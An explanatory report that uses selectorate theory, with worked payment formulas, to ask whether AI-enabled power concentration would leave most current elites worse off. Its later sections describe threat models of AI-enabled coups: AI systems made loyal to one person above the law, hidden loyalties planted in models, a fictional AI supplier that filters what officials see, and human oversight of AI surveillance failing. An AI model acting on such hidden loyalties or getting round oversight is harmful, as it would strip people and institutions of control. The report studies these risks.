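# Whether AI-enabled power concentration would leave most elites among the losers

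## The question, the groups involved and what counts as losing

AI-enabled power concentration means that a very small group of people uses advanced artificial intelligence to gain or keep control over most important political and economic decisions. The group might be a head of state with a few advisers, the executives of an AI company, or a mixture of both. Most writing on the subject is about ordinary citizens, whose labour and votes would stop mattering to the people in charge. It is harder to predict what would happen to people who are rich or powerful today. They might gain as a group because they own the machines that do the work, or nearly all of them might end up under the control of a group so small, and so well served by its AI systems, that it no longer needs them.

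The suspicion that AI catastrophe is a worry of the affluent goes back at least a decade. In the New York Times article *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem* (2016), the Microsoft researcher Kate Crawford argued that fear of machines smarter than humans was "hand-wringing" and a distraction from the sexism and racism already present in working systems. She wrote that "the loudest voices debating the potential dangers of superintelligence are affluent white men", and suggested that for them a machine predator was perhaps the biggest threat, while people who already faced bias had more immediate problems. *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), published in the left-wing magazine Jacobin, instead presents some of the wealthiest men in the world as the people who may be deciding humanity's fate. They include the Google cofounder Larry Page, who has reportedly called efforts to prevent extinction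 by AI "speciesist".

Crawford was writing about machines that turn on people, but her complaint extends easily to people who use obedient machines against one another. If AI catastrophe is a rich man's worry, or a rich man's project, one would expect the rich to benefit from concentrated power.

Rose Hadshar takes nearly the opposite view in *Extreme power concentration*, a 2025 profile for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. She writes that preventing such concentration is in the interests of most of today's powerful people, since "most of them stand to lose out if one small group gains control", but also that most of those who could gain are already very powerful. These claims are consistent because a small group of winners could come almost entirely from today's elite while nearly all of that elite loses.

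Hadshar supports her claim only briefly, saying that rivals might outcompete the people now on top. She was less sure of it in an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in December 2025. When the host, Zershaaneh Qureshi, argued that current elites would surely resist a development that threatened them, Hadshar replied that it was "not clear" the development would go against their material interests. The answer therefore depends on who belongs to the elite, how small the winning group is, and what counts as losing.

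Controlling a single institution, even a national government, does not meet the definition because, as Hadshar points out, no institution today makes all of the important decisions. The question also assumes that AI systems do what their controllers want. If the systems pursued their own goals, the controllers might be among the losers too, and the dispute about elites would be much less interesting.

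### Who the elites are

In this report, an elite is anyone who today has far more than ordinary influence through office, command of force, wealth or control of AI systems. Most of these categories are old. In *The Power Elite*, the sociologist C. Wright Mills (1956) thought that the American power structure had generally changed through shifts in the relative positions of political, economic and military institutions. A University of Delaware course text, also titled *The Power Elite*, lists his three groups as the highest political leaders, the major corporate owners and directors, and the high-ranking officers. AI adds the people who can decide what the most capable systems learn to do, whom those systems obey and who may use them.

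The best figures are for the United States. In July 2025 a government website listed 10,540 senior federal posts, including those for both political appointees and career executives, according to *Federal Workforce Data* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress. The number is approximate, because the auditors found at least 130 Senate-confirmed posts missing and some entries that looked like duplicates. It also leaves out the 535 members of Congress, the judges and the state governments. According to the Partnership for Public Service's *The politicization of federal leadership*, US presidents can make more than 4,000 political appointments, compared with a few dozen to a few hundred in most countries. Counting only the most influential posts gives a much smaller group. Thomas Dye, a political scientist who began studying top positions in 1972, found fewer than 250 people in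 such posts across all three branches of the federal government.

There are fewer commanders of force. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Framework for Congressional Management of DOD General and Flag Officers* (2026) reports 848 generals and admirals on active duty at the end of September 2025. Only 36 held four-star rank, the level of the service chiefs and combatant commanders. Police and intelligence chiefs also command force, though some already appear among the office-holders.

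A billion dollars is an arbitrary but convenient cutoff for owners of wealth. Forbes (2026) counted a record 989 American billionaires. InnovationMap (2026) reports that the 400 richest Americans hold about $8 trillion between them, and that it now takes $4.4 billion to join them.

Nobody keeps an official count of the people who control AI. Hadshar notes that a few companies do most of the development because it is so expensive, and she cites an estimate that training one model, Grok-4, cost $480 million. If five to ten companies matter, and each has ten to twenty executives, directors and senior engineers with real authority over the leading systems, the total is between 50 and 200 people. That range is a guess, and presumably fewer people have final authority.

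If we count 100 people as controllers of AI, the four groups total about 12,500 people, or roughly one American in 27,000. Some people belong to more than one group. President Trump is on the Forbes list, with an estimated $6.5 billion, and four of the five richest people on it (Elon Musk, Larry Page, Sergey Brin and Mark Zuckerberg) founded companies that build leading AI models. This overlap probably explains some of the intuition that concentrated power would favour the rich, because the best-known billionaires are disproportionately those with some control over AI. The other 980 or so own businesses such as property funds, oil companies and supermarkets.

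The core elite are the people whose support a ruler needs to stay in power. The non-core elite have rank or wealth, but the ruler could survive without their support. A general whose troops surround the capital is core to most rulers, while an admiral in charge of procurement probably is not, even though both get their influence from the military. A banker may be core during a debt crisis and non-core a year later. The distinction depends on the ruler's situation, so someone can fall from core to non-core without losing rank or wealth if the ruler finds another way to get the same thing done.

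### Three possible outcomes

Suppose first that the wealthy win as a class. AI does most of the work, income goes to whoever owns assets, and large fortunes of every kind grow. In the interview, Hadshar described a version of this in which returns are so high that anyone with any capital becomes very wealthy by present standards. Power might then rest with a fairly broad set of companies and governments. Even so, much of the elite could do badly, because most of its members live on salaries, and command and office now bring influence but not much capital. Federal office-holders outnumber billionaires by about ten to one, and the highest-ranking officers earn about $297,000 a year.

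An oligarchy of a few hundred people would be narrower. Hadshar imagines an America that still holds elections, but where biased AI systems help choose the candidates and the candidates compete over state handouts. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment. If there were 400 oligarchs, all from the present elite, about 97 percent of that elite would still be excluded from the group. Even if all 400 were billionaires, more than half of the billionaires would be excluded.

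The narrowest outcome leaves one person or a handful in control. A ruling circle of ten would include fewer than one in a thousand of today's elite. Hadshar's profile includes a fictional scenario showing how an oligarchy could shrink to a similarly small group. In it, the US government puts all AI development under a council of officials and company executives, and a firm called Apex obtains three of the nine seats. Apex also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2035 the executives of Apex and one other firm control what the remaining members see and which proposals reach them. Those members, who would count as elites by any definition, still have their seats but have lost their power without noticing.

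Hadshar describes a spectrum from a broad set of organisations to a handful of people, and the Apex story suggests that a country can move along it. An elite who joins a coalition of hundreds cannot be sure that it will stay that large.

### Four measures of losing

Whether someone loses depends on what is measured. Material living standard covers a person's housing, comfort, health and length of life. Share of total wealth is a person's wealth as a fraction of everyone's combined. It matters separately because some things, such as land and influence, stay scarce however rich a society becomes, and richer people can always outbid poorer ones for them. Political say is the ability to affect decisions by voting, holding office, spending money or threatening to withhold something. Personal safety is protection from being imprisoned, exiled or killed by those in power.

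A person's wealth can grow while their share of total wealth falls. Suppose a woman who owns a chain of private hospitals is worth $4.4 billion, just enough to enter the Forbes 400. She holds 0.055 percent of the list's combined wealth of $8 trillion. Ten people then use AI to take control of the country, but leave her property alone. Over the next fifteen years, her fortune grows tenfold after inflation, to $44 billion. The combined wealth of the 400 richest grows a hundredfold, to $800 trillion, with nearly all of the increase going to the ten. Her share falls to 0.0055 percent.

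Her living standard has risen. The extra money probably adds little, since she could already buy nearly anything on sale, but new medicine may give her decades of health that no amount of money could have bought before. Meanwhile, her share of the list's wealth has fallen by 90 percent, to 0.0055 percent, and the ten will get anything that both she and they want.

She has lost almost all her political influence. She used to finance Senate candidates, sue regulators and get her calls returned. She can still finance Senate candidates, but the Senate's votes do not bind the ten. Nobody has threatened her, but if one of the ten wants her hospitals, or remembers that she once funded a rival's campaign, no court, newspaper or general can stop him. Losing that protection counts as a loss even in years when nothing happens to her.

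Whether she counts as a loser also depends on what her life is compared with. She has gained on one measure and lost on three relative to her life today. But AI might have produced the same medicine in a country where power remained dispersed, in which case her gain came from the technology rather than from concentration. Hadshar makes this second comparison when she says that a future of well-fed people living on handouts would still be much less good than it could have been. A defender of concentrated power would have to show that the medicine arrived sooner, or more safely, because ten people were in charge.

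There is no agreed way to weigh the four measures against each other. Someone who values comfort and never cared for politics might accept the hospital owner's position. Hadshar herself asked whether people would "sell their birthright for a lot of money", and said she worried that they would. Anyone who claims that most elites would lose therefore has to say which measure they are using, and evidence about wealth alone cannot settle a claim about safety.

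### The argument that most elites would lose

Hadshar reasons about ordinary citizens in roughly the following way. Governments now have selfish reasons to look after their people, who work, pay taxes and may rebel. Rulers whose power was secure without any of this would have no incentive to go on promoting most people's interests, however kindly they began. The same reasoning extends to people much higher up, and it then has four premises:

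1. Elites receive a share of wealth and power because rulers need them.
2. AI can remove that need.
3. A ruler free of the need will not reliably keep sharing.
4. Most elites are outside the circle that controls the AI.

It follows that most of today's elites could not count on keeping what they have.

In the first premise, "share" includes payments, posts, contracts and the ordinary security of property. The owner of a hotel chain, for example, is plainly non-core, since no ruler needs him in particular. He keeps his hotels because rulers need investors and taxpayers in general, and because they depend on judges and officials who uphold property law. He could lose his share when those people stop being useful to rulers.

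The second premise concerns the need for human cooperation. Hadshar said in the interview that anyone who wants to launch a coup, run Amazon or invade a country currently needs a great many people willing to help. AI systems could do that work instead, provided they obey one person or a small group over the law and the institutions they serve. The premise is about what AI makes possible and includes no timeline.

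The word "reliably" is essential to the third premise, which claims only that nothing would force a ruler to keep sharing. He might still share for decades out of affection, habit or principle, but his former allies would depend on his goodwill and, after him, on his successor's.

The fourth premise is about how many people would be excluded, which depends on the outcome. A ruling circle of ten would exclude almost everyone, a circle of several hundred would exclude somewhat fewer, and a world in which every large shareholder has real control might exclude only people on salaries. The first premise is a claim about how rulers have always behaved. Political scientists have worked it out most precisely in selectorate theory, an account of how many supporters a leader has to reward to stay in power.

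## Why rulers share wealth and power: selectorate theory

The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow published the full theory in their book *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). In their account, a ruler wants first to stay in office and then to control as much money as he can. He shares wealth because certain people could remove him, and he shares it mainly with them. Whom he likes matters only when he chooses between equally useful people.

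### Supporters and their possible replacements

The selectorate (S) is everyone with a formal or practical role in choosing the leader, and he draws his supporters from it. The winning coalition (W) is the part of the selectorate whose support is enough to keep him in power. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2001), in *Political Competition and Economic Growth*, give the example of England in 1199, when Richard I died and the whole selectorate was 197 barons and the pope, who had to choose among three claimants. In the Soviet Union, almost any citizen had a tiny chance of rising to prominence, so the selectorate was nearly the entire electorate, but the winning coalition was small. Iraq under Saddam Hussein had universal suffrage, yet Saddam needed the support of only the Republican Guard and his own kinsmen.

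In an autocracy, then, the core elite are the members of the winning coalition.

A ruler can reward supporters with private goods, which only they receive, such as contracts, monopolies, posts and permission to take bribes, or with public goods, which benefit everybody. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) shows how the choice depends on the size of the coalition he needs to stay in power. In one example, a leader has $1,000, which would buy a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If he needs ten supporters, he can give each of them $100 in cash, which they will prefer to the public good. If he needs a hundred, he can give each only $10, and they will prefer the public good. The switch comes at fifty supporters.

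In selectorate theory, public goods include property rights and the rule of law. A non-core elite such as the hotel owner therefore gets secure property as a by-product of the ruler's bargain with a coalition too large to pay in cash.

### What a rival can offer

In the model, a rival challenges the ruler in every period. The rival needs W supporters, including at least one of the ruler's current supporters. His best offer is to spend all of the state's revenue on them in his first period in power.

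A challenger cannot credibly promise to keep paying his supporters in later periods. Once in office, he will learn which members of the selectorate he likes and trusts and build a lasting coalition from them, and they may not be the people who put him there. Selectorate theory assumes that every member of the selectorate has the same chance, W/S, of ending up in that coalition. The sitting ruler has already chosen his lasting coalition, so his supporters can expect payments for as long as he rules.

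This difference produces the loyalty norm. When W is small compared with S, a supporter who defects to a rival gets one large payment and then probably nothing, so supporters stay loyal even to a ruler who pays them much less than a rival would. According to selectorate theory, a ruler who could design his own institutions would therefore choose a small coalition and a large selectorate. Rigged elections with universal suffrage fit that description, because they make the whole population possible substitutes for any disloyal supporter.

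We can work through a simplified version by hand if we leave out public goods and assume that a supporter values money in proportion to the amount. Let R be the ruler's revenue per period and z the payment to each supporter. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be how much a supporter values a dollar next period relative to a dollar now.

A supporter who stays receives z now and in every later period, which is worth z/(1−δ) in total. A supporter who deserts receives R/W once, and afterwards receives z with probability W/S. The ruler pays just enough to make the two options equal:

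z/(1−δ) = R/W + [δ/(1−δ)] × (W/S) × z

Solving for z gives:

z = (1−δ)(R/W) / (1 − δW/S)

The survival condition in the original model also includes public goods and a small term for personal liking, and it allows the value of an extra dollar to decline. If we set public goods and liking to zero and make value proportional to money, the condition in the 2002 article becomes exactly this formula, which applies when W is no more than about half of S. The survival condition in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith 2008) reduces to the same formula. The simplified version keeps the main results of the original: the ruler's total spending on supporters rises with W and R and falls with S and δ.

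### The worked numbers

A hypothetical country has revenue of $1,000 million a year, a selectorate of 1,000 people and a δ of 0.9. The following table shows, in millions of dollars a year, how the money divides as the coalition shrinks.

| Coalition size (W) | Each supporter receives | All supporters receive | Ruler keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.36 | 182 | 818 |
| 100 | 1.10 | 110 | 890 |
| 10 | 10.1 | 101 | 899 |
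| 1 | 100.1 | 100 | 900 |
| 0 | – | 0 | 1,000 |

When the coalition shrinks from 500 members to ten, the ten who remain each receive about 28 times as much as before. The other 490 lose everything they were receiving, about $178 million in total. Of that, $97 million goes to the remaining ten and $81 million to the ruler. Because the ruler keeps part of this money, the original coalition must lose as a group, however much the remaining members gain.

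The formula does not cover a coalition of zero, because it would require dividing by zero. As W falls, total pay approaches (1−δ)R, here $100 million, and it is still near that level when only one supporter is left. If that supporter's desertion would bring down the ruler, he can still sell his support to a rival for the entire treasury, so the ruler has to keep paying him a large sum. If no desertion could bring the ruler down, he would not have to pay anyone. Going from one supporter to none saves the ruler $100 million a year, more than the $82 million he saved by cutting the coalition from 500 to one.

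As W, the size of the winning coalition, shrinks, most members are in danger long before it reaches zero. For the last few, the danger comes suddenly. The final ten members, for example, could earn more as power became concentrated, until the ruler stopped needing them. Whether AI could bring W close to zero depends on which jobs still require loyal people, which the formula does not cover.

"Nobody receives anything" at W = 0 means only that nobody is paid for political support. The ruler might still buy food or hire a gardener at the going rate, and he might give money away. In selectorate theory, whatever a ruler does not need to spend to stay in power is his to use as he likes. In a 2022 talk at Harvard's Growth Lab, transcribed in its series *#DevTalks*, Bueno de Mesquita mentioned civic-minded projects and a Swiss bank account as possible uses. At W = 0 the ruler can use the whole budget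 this way, and the theory does not predict how he will spend it.

The exact amounts depend on the assumptions. If δ is 0.5, meaning supporters care much less about the future, each of the ten receives about $50 million instead of $10 million. Impatient supporters must be paid more because a rival's one-time payment tempts them more. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues write that "patience is not a virtue", at least for supporters who want to be paid well. Payments also depend on the size of the selectorate. If the ten come from a group of only twenty officers, a deserter has an even chance of a place in the next coalition, and each supporter receives $18 million at the original δ. A member of a small junta is therefore in a stronger position than a member of an equally small circle at the top of a mass party.

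### Why supporters fear a purge

In the simplified version, a supporter's payment falls steadily as the coalition grows to half the selectorate. Once public goods are included, his welfare falls at first and then rises, because a ruler with many supporters has to spend more of the budget and spends it on things that everyone enjoys. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's numerical example, welfare is lowest at a coalition of 377. Members of a large coalition have good reason to oppose shrinking it at all, while each member of a small one would like the others dismissed.

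Coalition members do not know who would be removed, however. Suppose the ruler plans to cut the coalition from 500 to ten, and none of the 500 knows where he ranks in the ruler's favour. Each has a one-in-fifty chance of receiving $10.1 million, which is worth about $0.20 million on average, less than the $0.36 million he already has for certain. He should therefore oppose the plan, and he can act by joining a rival before the purge begins.

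For this reason, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue, a ruler has to present a purge as an accomplished fact. Their example is Saddam Hussein, who became president of Iraq on 16 July 1979. Six days later he called the leading figures of the government to a meeting, announced that he had uncovered a plot, which was probably invented, and read out the names of 68 alleged members. Guards led them out one at a time, and those he did not name cheered him. The regime later executed 22 of the 68, and Saddam distributed a video of the meeting around the country.

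In the original model, a new ruler learns everyone's loyalty as soon as he takes office. *Political Life Cycles*, by Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (published online in September 2025), makes the learning gradual. Supporters all behave as they think the ruler would like, so he takes years to find out whom he trusts. Meanwhile, he keeps assuring all of them that he values them until he replaces them. A new ruler's supporters are therefore nervous, and he must pay them well. Two of the 21 ministers in Fidel Castro's first cabinet were gone by the end of 1959, and he replaced four more in 1960. Kim Jong-un removed his uncle Jang Song-thaek, who had helped bring him to power, about a year after consolidating his rule.

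Supporters who survive this period can be more confident of staying, so the ruler can give them less. Melnick and colleagues find that total benefits, public goods and freedoms all decline the longer a leader is in power, while private goods make up a growing share of what remains. They describe the effect as small compared with the differences between types of government. Still, for members of the elite who help someone to power, the first year's rewards are not a reliable guide to later ones.

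Leaders' own survival follows a similar pattern. In the working paper *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimate that after five years in office, a leader with the smallest kind of coalition faces less than a sixth of his initial risk of removal. For a leader with the largest kind, the risk falls by only about 4 percent. A ruler with few supporters therefore depends on them most at first, when they know least about his intentions.

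### Coups, revolutions and purges

In the basic model, the only threat to a leader is a rival who competes under the existing rules. *Political Succession* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2017) adds coups, mass uprisings and shocks to the economy, government revenue and the leader's health. These dangers reinforce one another. A supporter is loyal because he expects payments to continue, so a leader who looks likely to fall to a revolution or die of cancer becomes less valuable to him. He might then stay loyal, join the uprising or help organise a coup, and the mere possibility that he will stand aside encourages protesters.

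The ruler's best response depends on whom he fears most. If he fears the public, he can provide more public goods and enlarge the coalition, which makes government more democratic. If he fears his own supporters, he can dismiss the ones he suspects and concentrate rewards on the rest. In this model, rulers purge to survive, and a purge can follow from a well-founded fear as easily as from cruelty. Leaders may also overpay supporters before purging them. In the 2022 talk at the Growth Lab, Bueno de Mesquita said that supporters who keep receiving more than it should take to keep them loyal should expect a purge, and that this expectation might lead them to plot a coup first.

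Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, test these claims with 7,269 yearly observations from 162 countries. They estimate each leader's risk of a coup and of a revolution from factors such as protests, economic growth, illness and time in office, then compare the coalition's size one year before each observation with its size two years after. In one version of the analysis, a ten-percentage-point higher coup risk is associated with a coalition about 0.04 smaller on a scale from 0 to 1, while the same increase in revolution risk is associated with one about 0.014 larger. The link between coup risk and shrinking coalitions appears mainly in countries with mid-sized coalitions.

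The evidence of purges is indirect, because the index estimates coalition size from such things as the freedom of opposition parties and the independence of election officials. A fall in the index means that politics has become more closed, but not necessarily that the ruler has dismissed a general. Records of named officials and officers are better evidence of what happens to the people around a ruler.

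### Revenue that does not depend on people's work

Rulers usually get much of their money by taxing people who work. A government that shuts down newspapers, restricts travel and bans meetings makes a revolution harder to organise, but it also makes the economy less productive and so reduces its own income. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith use the term "free resources" for money that does not depend on the population's work, chiefly foreign aid and income from oil and minerals. A ruler with plenty of it can suppress information and assembly without losing much income.

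Free resources also give citizens more reason to overthrow a ruler who depends on a small coalition, because they would benefit far more from the money under a broader government. Empirical tests of the theory suggest that governments with free resources respond to revolutionary pressure by cutting public goods and becoming more authoritarian, while those without them tend to provide more public goods and democratise.

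In their working paper on government finance, the same authors find that additional non-tax revenue worth 10 percent of GDP roughly halves the risk of removal for a leader with a small coalition. The same amount of extra oil income reduces that risk by about 20 percent. When they add foreign aid to the oil analysis, neither estimate is statistically significant. Leaders with large coalitions get no measurable benefit from any of these sources. These results are correlations, and oil states differ from other states in more ways than their revenue. Even so, this is the pattern one would expect if rulers looked after people partly because they needed the taxes.

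An economy that ran on AI instead of human labour would yield the same kind of revenue, perhaps in much larger amounts. This would benefit those still in the coalition. In the simplified formula, each supporter's pay is proportional to R, so if revenue rises from $1,000 million to $10,000 million, each of the ten receives about $101 million instead of $10 million. It would not help the hotel owner, whose taxes the ruler would no longer need. A larger R does not increase what the ruler must pay people he does not need at all.

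### Disputes over the statistics

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) tested selectorate theory by checking whether countries with larger coalitions had more public goods, such as health care and civil liberties, and less corruption. Nearly every test supported the theory. But countries with large coalitions are mostly democracies, which might produce these benefits for other reasons, such as a free press or a political culture that punishes theft.

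Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found a mistake in how the book separated the effects of coalition size and democracy. Its measures of the two are strongly correlated, at about 0.8, and an ordinary regression credits neither with the variation they share. The book instead controlled only for the part of democracy that coalition size could not explain, which credited all of the shared variation to coalition size. Clarke and Stone proved that this had the same effect on the coalition estimate as leaving democracy out entirely.

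When Clarke and Stone reran the regressions with the actual control variables, 33 of the 70 results for coalition size either lost statistical significance or became significant in the opposite direction. The original procedure had exaggerated the effect in 64 of the 70. The book had associated the largest coalitions with almost 13.5 more years of life expectancy than the smallest, which Clarke and Stone estimated was more than four times too large. In the rerun, larger coalitions were associated with less government spending rather than more.

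Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) defended their theory in the same issue of the journal. *Retesting Selectorate Theory* accepted the statistical criticism but not the conclusion. In new tests that controlled for other elements of democracy, coalition size had a significant effect in the expected direction for 28 of 31 public and private goods. It also explained more of the variation than the remaining aspects of democracy did for 25 of the 31.

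This reply saves much of the theory if the measure of coalition size can be trusted. Nobody can count the people a dictator needs to stay in power. The original index instead gave a country one point for each of four features: a civilian government, a chief executive who did not inherit office or win a rigged election, open recruitment to that office, and competitive parties. Dividing the total by four gave only five possible values. Singapore under Lee Kuan Yew scored 0.75, the same as India. That score is defensible, and the index's creators tried to defend it, but it does not measure how many people could have brought Lee down by deserting him.

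Bueno de Mesquita and Smith built a newer, finer measure of coalition size, which can take thousands of values. It combines four indicators from V-Dem, a database in which country experts rate political institutions back to 1789. The indicators are the autonomy of election officials, the autonomy of opposition parties, the barriers to forming parties, and whether succession is closed to people outside a family, army or ruling party. *A new indicator of coalition size* (2022) compares the index with eight common measures of regime type across 30 measures of government policy. The new index generally fits the data better, including among non-democracies alone.

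That last result partly answers the complaint that coalition size is just another name for democracy. But the new index still measures how open politics is, and only indirectly how many people a ruler needs. These tests also can't cover a coalition of zero, because every ruler in the data needed somebody. The claim that payment stops when the coalition reaches zero therefore rests on the model's logic, and the statistics neither support nor undermine it.

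### Small coalitions that governed well

In *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* (2015), Mary Gallagher and Jonathan Hanson call the theory "a blunt instrument" for understanding authoritarian rule. They argue that the selectorate and the winning coalition are hard to identify where no effective rules govern the transfer of power. Unlike voters in a presidential election, who can tell roughly how many votes make a majority, a dictator may not learn how many officers he needs until too many have left him.

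The most damaging counterexamples to selectorate theory in Gallagher and Hanson's *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory* (2013) are in East Asia. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, China and Vietnam all grew quickly under narrow elites, although the theory implies they should have looked more like North Korea. Gallagher and Hanson attribute this failure partly to the model's treatment of public goods, which groups schools and roads with free speech and free assembly. A ruler in the model cannot supply more of one and less of the other, but China's rulers have done so for decades.

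Smith and Bueno de Mesquita faced the same objection at the Growth Lab. Bueno de Mesquita answered that a leader who fears a mass uprising may do better by enlarging his coalition and providing more public goods, which is why some autocracies become "tigers" and others do not. He also reported that coalition size has no significant effect on average growth, but that growth varies much more in countries with small coalitions, especially when leaders change. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it implies that an investor can infer rather little about whether he will prosper from the size of the ruling coalition.

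The East Asian cases count against any claim that the rich must suffer whenever a few people hold power. Factory owners there were often outside the inner circle and still made fortunes. But the rulers had strong reasons to want productive factories and skilled workers, since growth helped keep them in office. The cases fit the premise that rulers share with people they need, and they show that rulers can need many more people than the few who could carry out a coup.

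### Supporters who are hard to replace

The other main criticism is that the model assumes a ruler's supporters all want the same things, carry the same weight and receive the same rewards. Gallagher and Hanson object that this leaves out much of politics, because a coalition of industrialists will demand different policies from a coalition of landowners or colonels, even if the coalitions are the same size. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues acknowledged in 2002 that the assumption was a simplification and said they had developed companion models to examine it.

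The assumption that members of the selectorate are interchangeable also affects how much each supporter can demand. It gives every deserter the same chance, W/S, of a place in the next ruler's coalition. But a general whose troops surround the capital has a better chance, because any future ruler would need him too. If q is one person's own chance of being in the next coalition, the simplified formula becomes z = (1−δ)(R/W)/(1−δq).

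In the table's coalition of ten, an ordinary member, with a q of 0.01, receives $10.1 million a year. A general whom no ruler can do without has a q of 1 and receives $100 million, more than the other nine members combined. He has little to fear from deserting, so the ruler has to match everything a rival could pay him.

Now suppose a second officer becomes able to command the same troops, and q falls to one half. The general's pay drops to $18 million. The coalition still has ten members, including him, but he has lost more than four-fifths of his income.

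## Which allies AI could replace and who would still be needed

The general in that example lost most of his income because a second officer could do his job. An AI system that could do the job would weaken him further, since the second officer also wants pay and might desert. Whether AI can remove a ruler's need for people depends on their jobs. For each job, we need to know what harm its holders could do by stopping work or changing sides, and what a machine would have to do before the ruler could ignore that threat.

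The fullest treatment is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It argues that advanced AI would let a leader replace soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse to cooperate, with singularly loyal AI systems, built to obey one person or a small group above law and institutions. It also warns that someone inside an AI project could give its systems a hidden loyalty to himself, and that a few people could keep the most capable systems for their own use.

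The paper's argument concerns AI far more capable than anything available when it was written. Such AI would outperform the best human experts at strategy, weapons design and public administration, and it could also control robots. The paper's most important point for elites is that a coup leader who started out with human supporters could, after seizing power, act entirely as they pleased "by replacing all humans, including their closest allies, with loyal AI systems".

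### Armed force

Soldiers, police and their officers keep rulers in power, and they can also remove them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes two limits that this places on a government. First, a government cannot antagonise its security forces too much, or do too much harm to the part of the population they come from, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while someone else did. Second, whole organisations and individual soldiers can refuse particular orders. These limits have applied even to totalitarian states.

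An officer's power depends heavily on what other officers expect. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh argues that soldiers want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side, so a coup succeeds once they believe everyone else has accepted it. A respected general is valuable to a ruler partly because he can influence those beliefs.

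To replace a commander and his troops, AI would have to use force without human crews and obey the ruler even when his orders broke the law. The second condition depends more on politics than on technology. Davidson told AXRP that American soldiers are strongly loyal to the Constitution, but that current law might permit robots that just follow the commander-in-chief, because its drafters did not have a robot army in mind. Forethought adds that a head of state could present this obedience as following the normal chain of command, and that the threat of war might rush the decision.

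A ruler might not need to automate the whole military. According to Forethought, past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. But this also makes a partly automated army dangerous for the ruler, because someone else who gained control of a small force might be able to overthrow him. He would have to keep his remaining human commanders content, or at least divided, until the machines could deter all of them together. Generals would therefore probably lose their influence late, and perhaps suddenly.

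In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho gives the example of the samurai of nineteenth-century Japan, an armed elite that lost its place. They were among the most skilled swordsmen in the world, but they were no match for conscripted peasants with modern rifles, and their social position soon disappeared. Many leaders of the new government had been samurai themselves, so the winners and most of the losers came from the same class. Japan's rulers still needed officers to lead the conscripts, but a ruler with autonomous weapons might not.

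### Administration

A ruler depends on officials to carry out his decisions, and they can delay an order, apply it leniently, leak it or refuse. Some, such as judges and election commissioners, have the authority to rule against him. Kulveit and colleagues expect rulers to find AI attractive because systems that stay under control do not build independent power bases or challenge authority out of personal conviction. Forethought notes that governments often have legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a ruler could also investigate every opponent's taxes and licences, without employing the officials most likely to object.

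An AI system would need legal authority as well as competence to replace an official. When the AXRP host, Daniel Filan, asked why other people would not use their own AI to stop a would-be autocrat, Davidson answered that they could use it to analyse a decision and recommend a different one, but could not install it in a body that the government controls. When a government automates an office, the official's power passes to whoever chooses the system and sets its instructions.

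Keeping officials on as supervisors might not preserve much of their influence. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems used for surveillance and policing, including licence-plate readers and facial-recognition vans, in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. The people using the systems repeatedly failed to follow the rules for human oversight, which made those rules useless. Systems under direct executive control, especially in security and military institutions, often escaped formal oversight altogether. The study covers only well-documented systems of a worrying kind, so it cannot show how common these failures are. But it does show that an official can have a formal role in a decision without being able, or willing, to obstruct it.

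### Information about rivals

Intelligence chiefs and secret police tell a ruler who is plotting against him. They can also conceal a plot, join it, or use what they know about the ruler against him. An AI system that replaced them would need access to private messages, location data and bank records, and would have to distinguish conspiracy from ordinary complaints.

The cost would probably not be an obstacle, because elites are few. The rough count given earlier was 12,500 people in the United States. If a ruler assigned the equivalent of ten full-time analysts to each of them, he would need 125,000, about the size of a very large human intelligence service. Forethought estimates that by 2030 AI companies could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of a human-level system, if the systems were as computationally efficient as the brain.

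Surveillance of this kind would also remove a protection that elites now have. If a new ruler could use AI to learn whom to trust within months, rather than over the years that Melnick and colleagues describe, purges might come much earlier.

The best evidence so far is about surveillance of the public. Carvalho cites research by Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition technology after episodes of unrest and that the purchases helped to suppress further unrest. But cameras are better at detecting a crowd than a private agreement between a few officers. A ruler who relied on AI for surveillance might also become dependent on the people who ran it, as the council in Hadshar's story came to depend on Apex.

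### Revenue

Workers, investors and business owners have had political power because they pay for the state and can strike, hide their income or move abroad. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on the origins of democracy and finds that rulers shared power partly because they needed large armies, taxes to pay for wars, and educated workers. Most European laws granting universal suffrage date from around the time of major wars.

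Wealthy people with movable assets were also protected because a government that taxed them too heavily might drive them away, so they had less to fear from democracy. Oil fields cannot be moved, which von Knebel offers as one reason oil states have remained authoritarian despite becoming rich.

AI would make these people dispensable if it could produce what the state needs, or generate enough taxable income, without their work or investment. The owners of AI companies might then have more influence than any taxpayer has today, because a few of them would provide most of the state's revenue. Carvalho expects that as income tax falls, governments will have to make a deal with the AI sector, and that the sector will gain considerable power over what the state finances.

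Whether that power would last depends on whether the government could run the AI without its owners. A data centre, like an oil well, can't be moved abroad quickly. If the government could seize it and keep it working, the owners would have little to bargain with. If only the company's own staff could operate the models, both staff and owners would be in a much stronger position.

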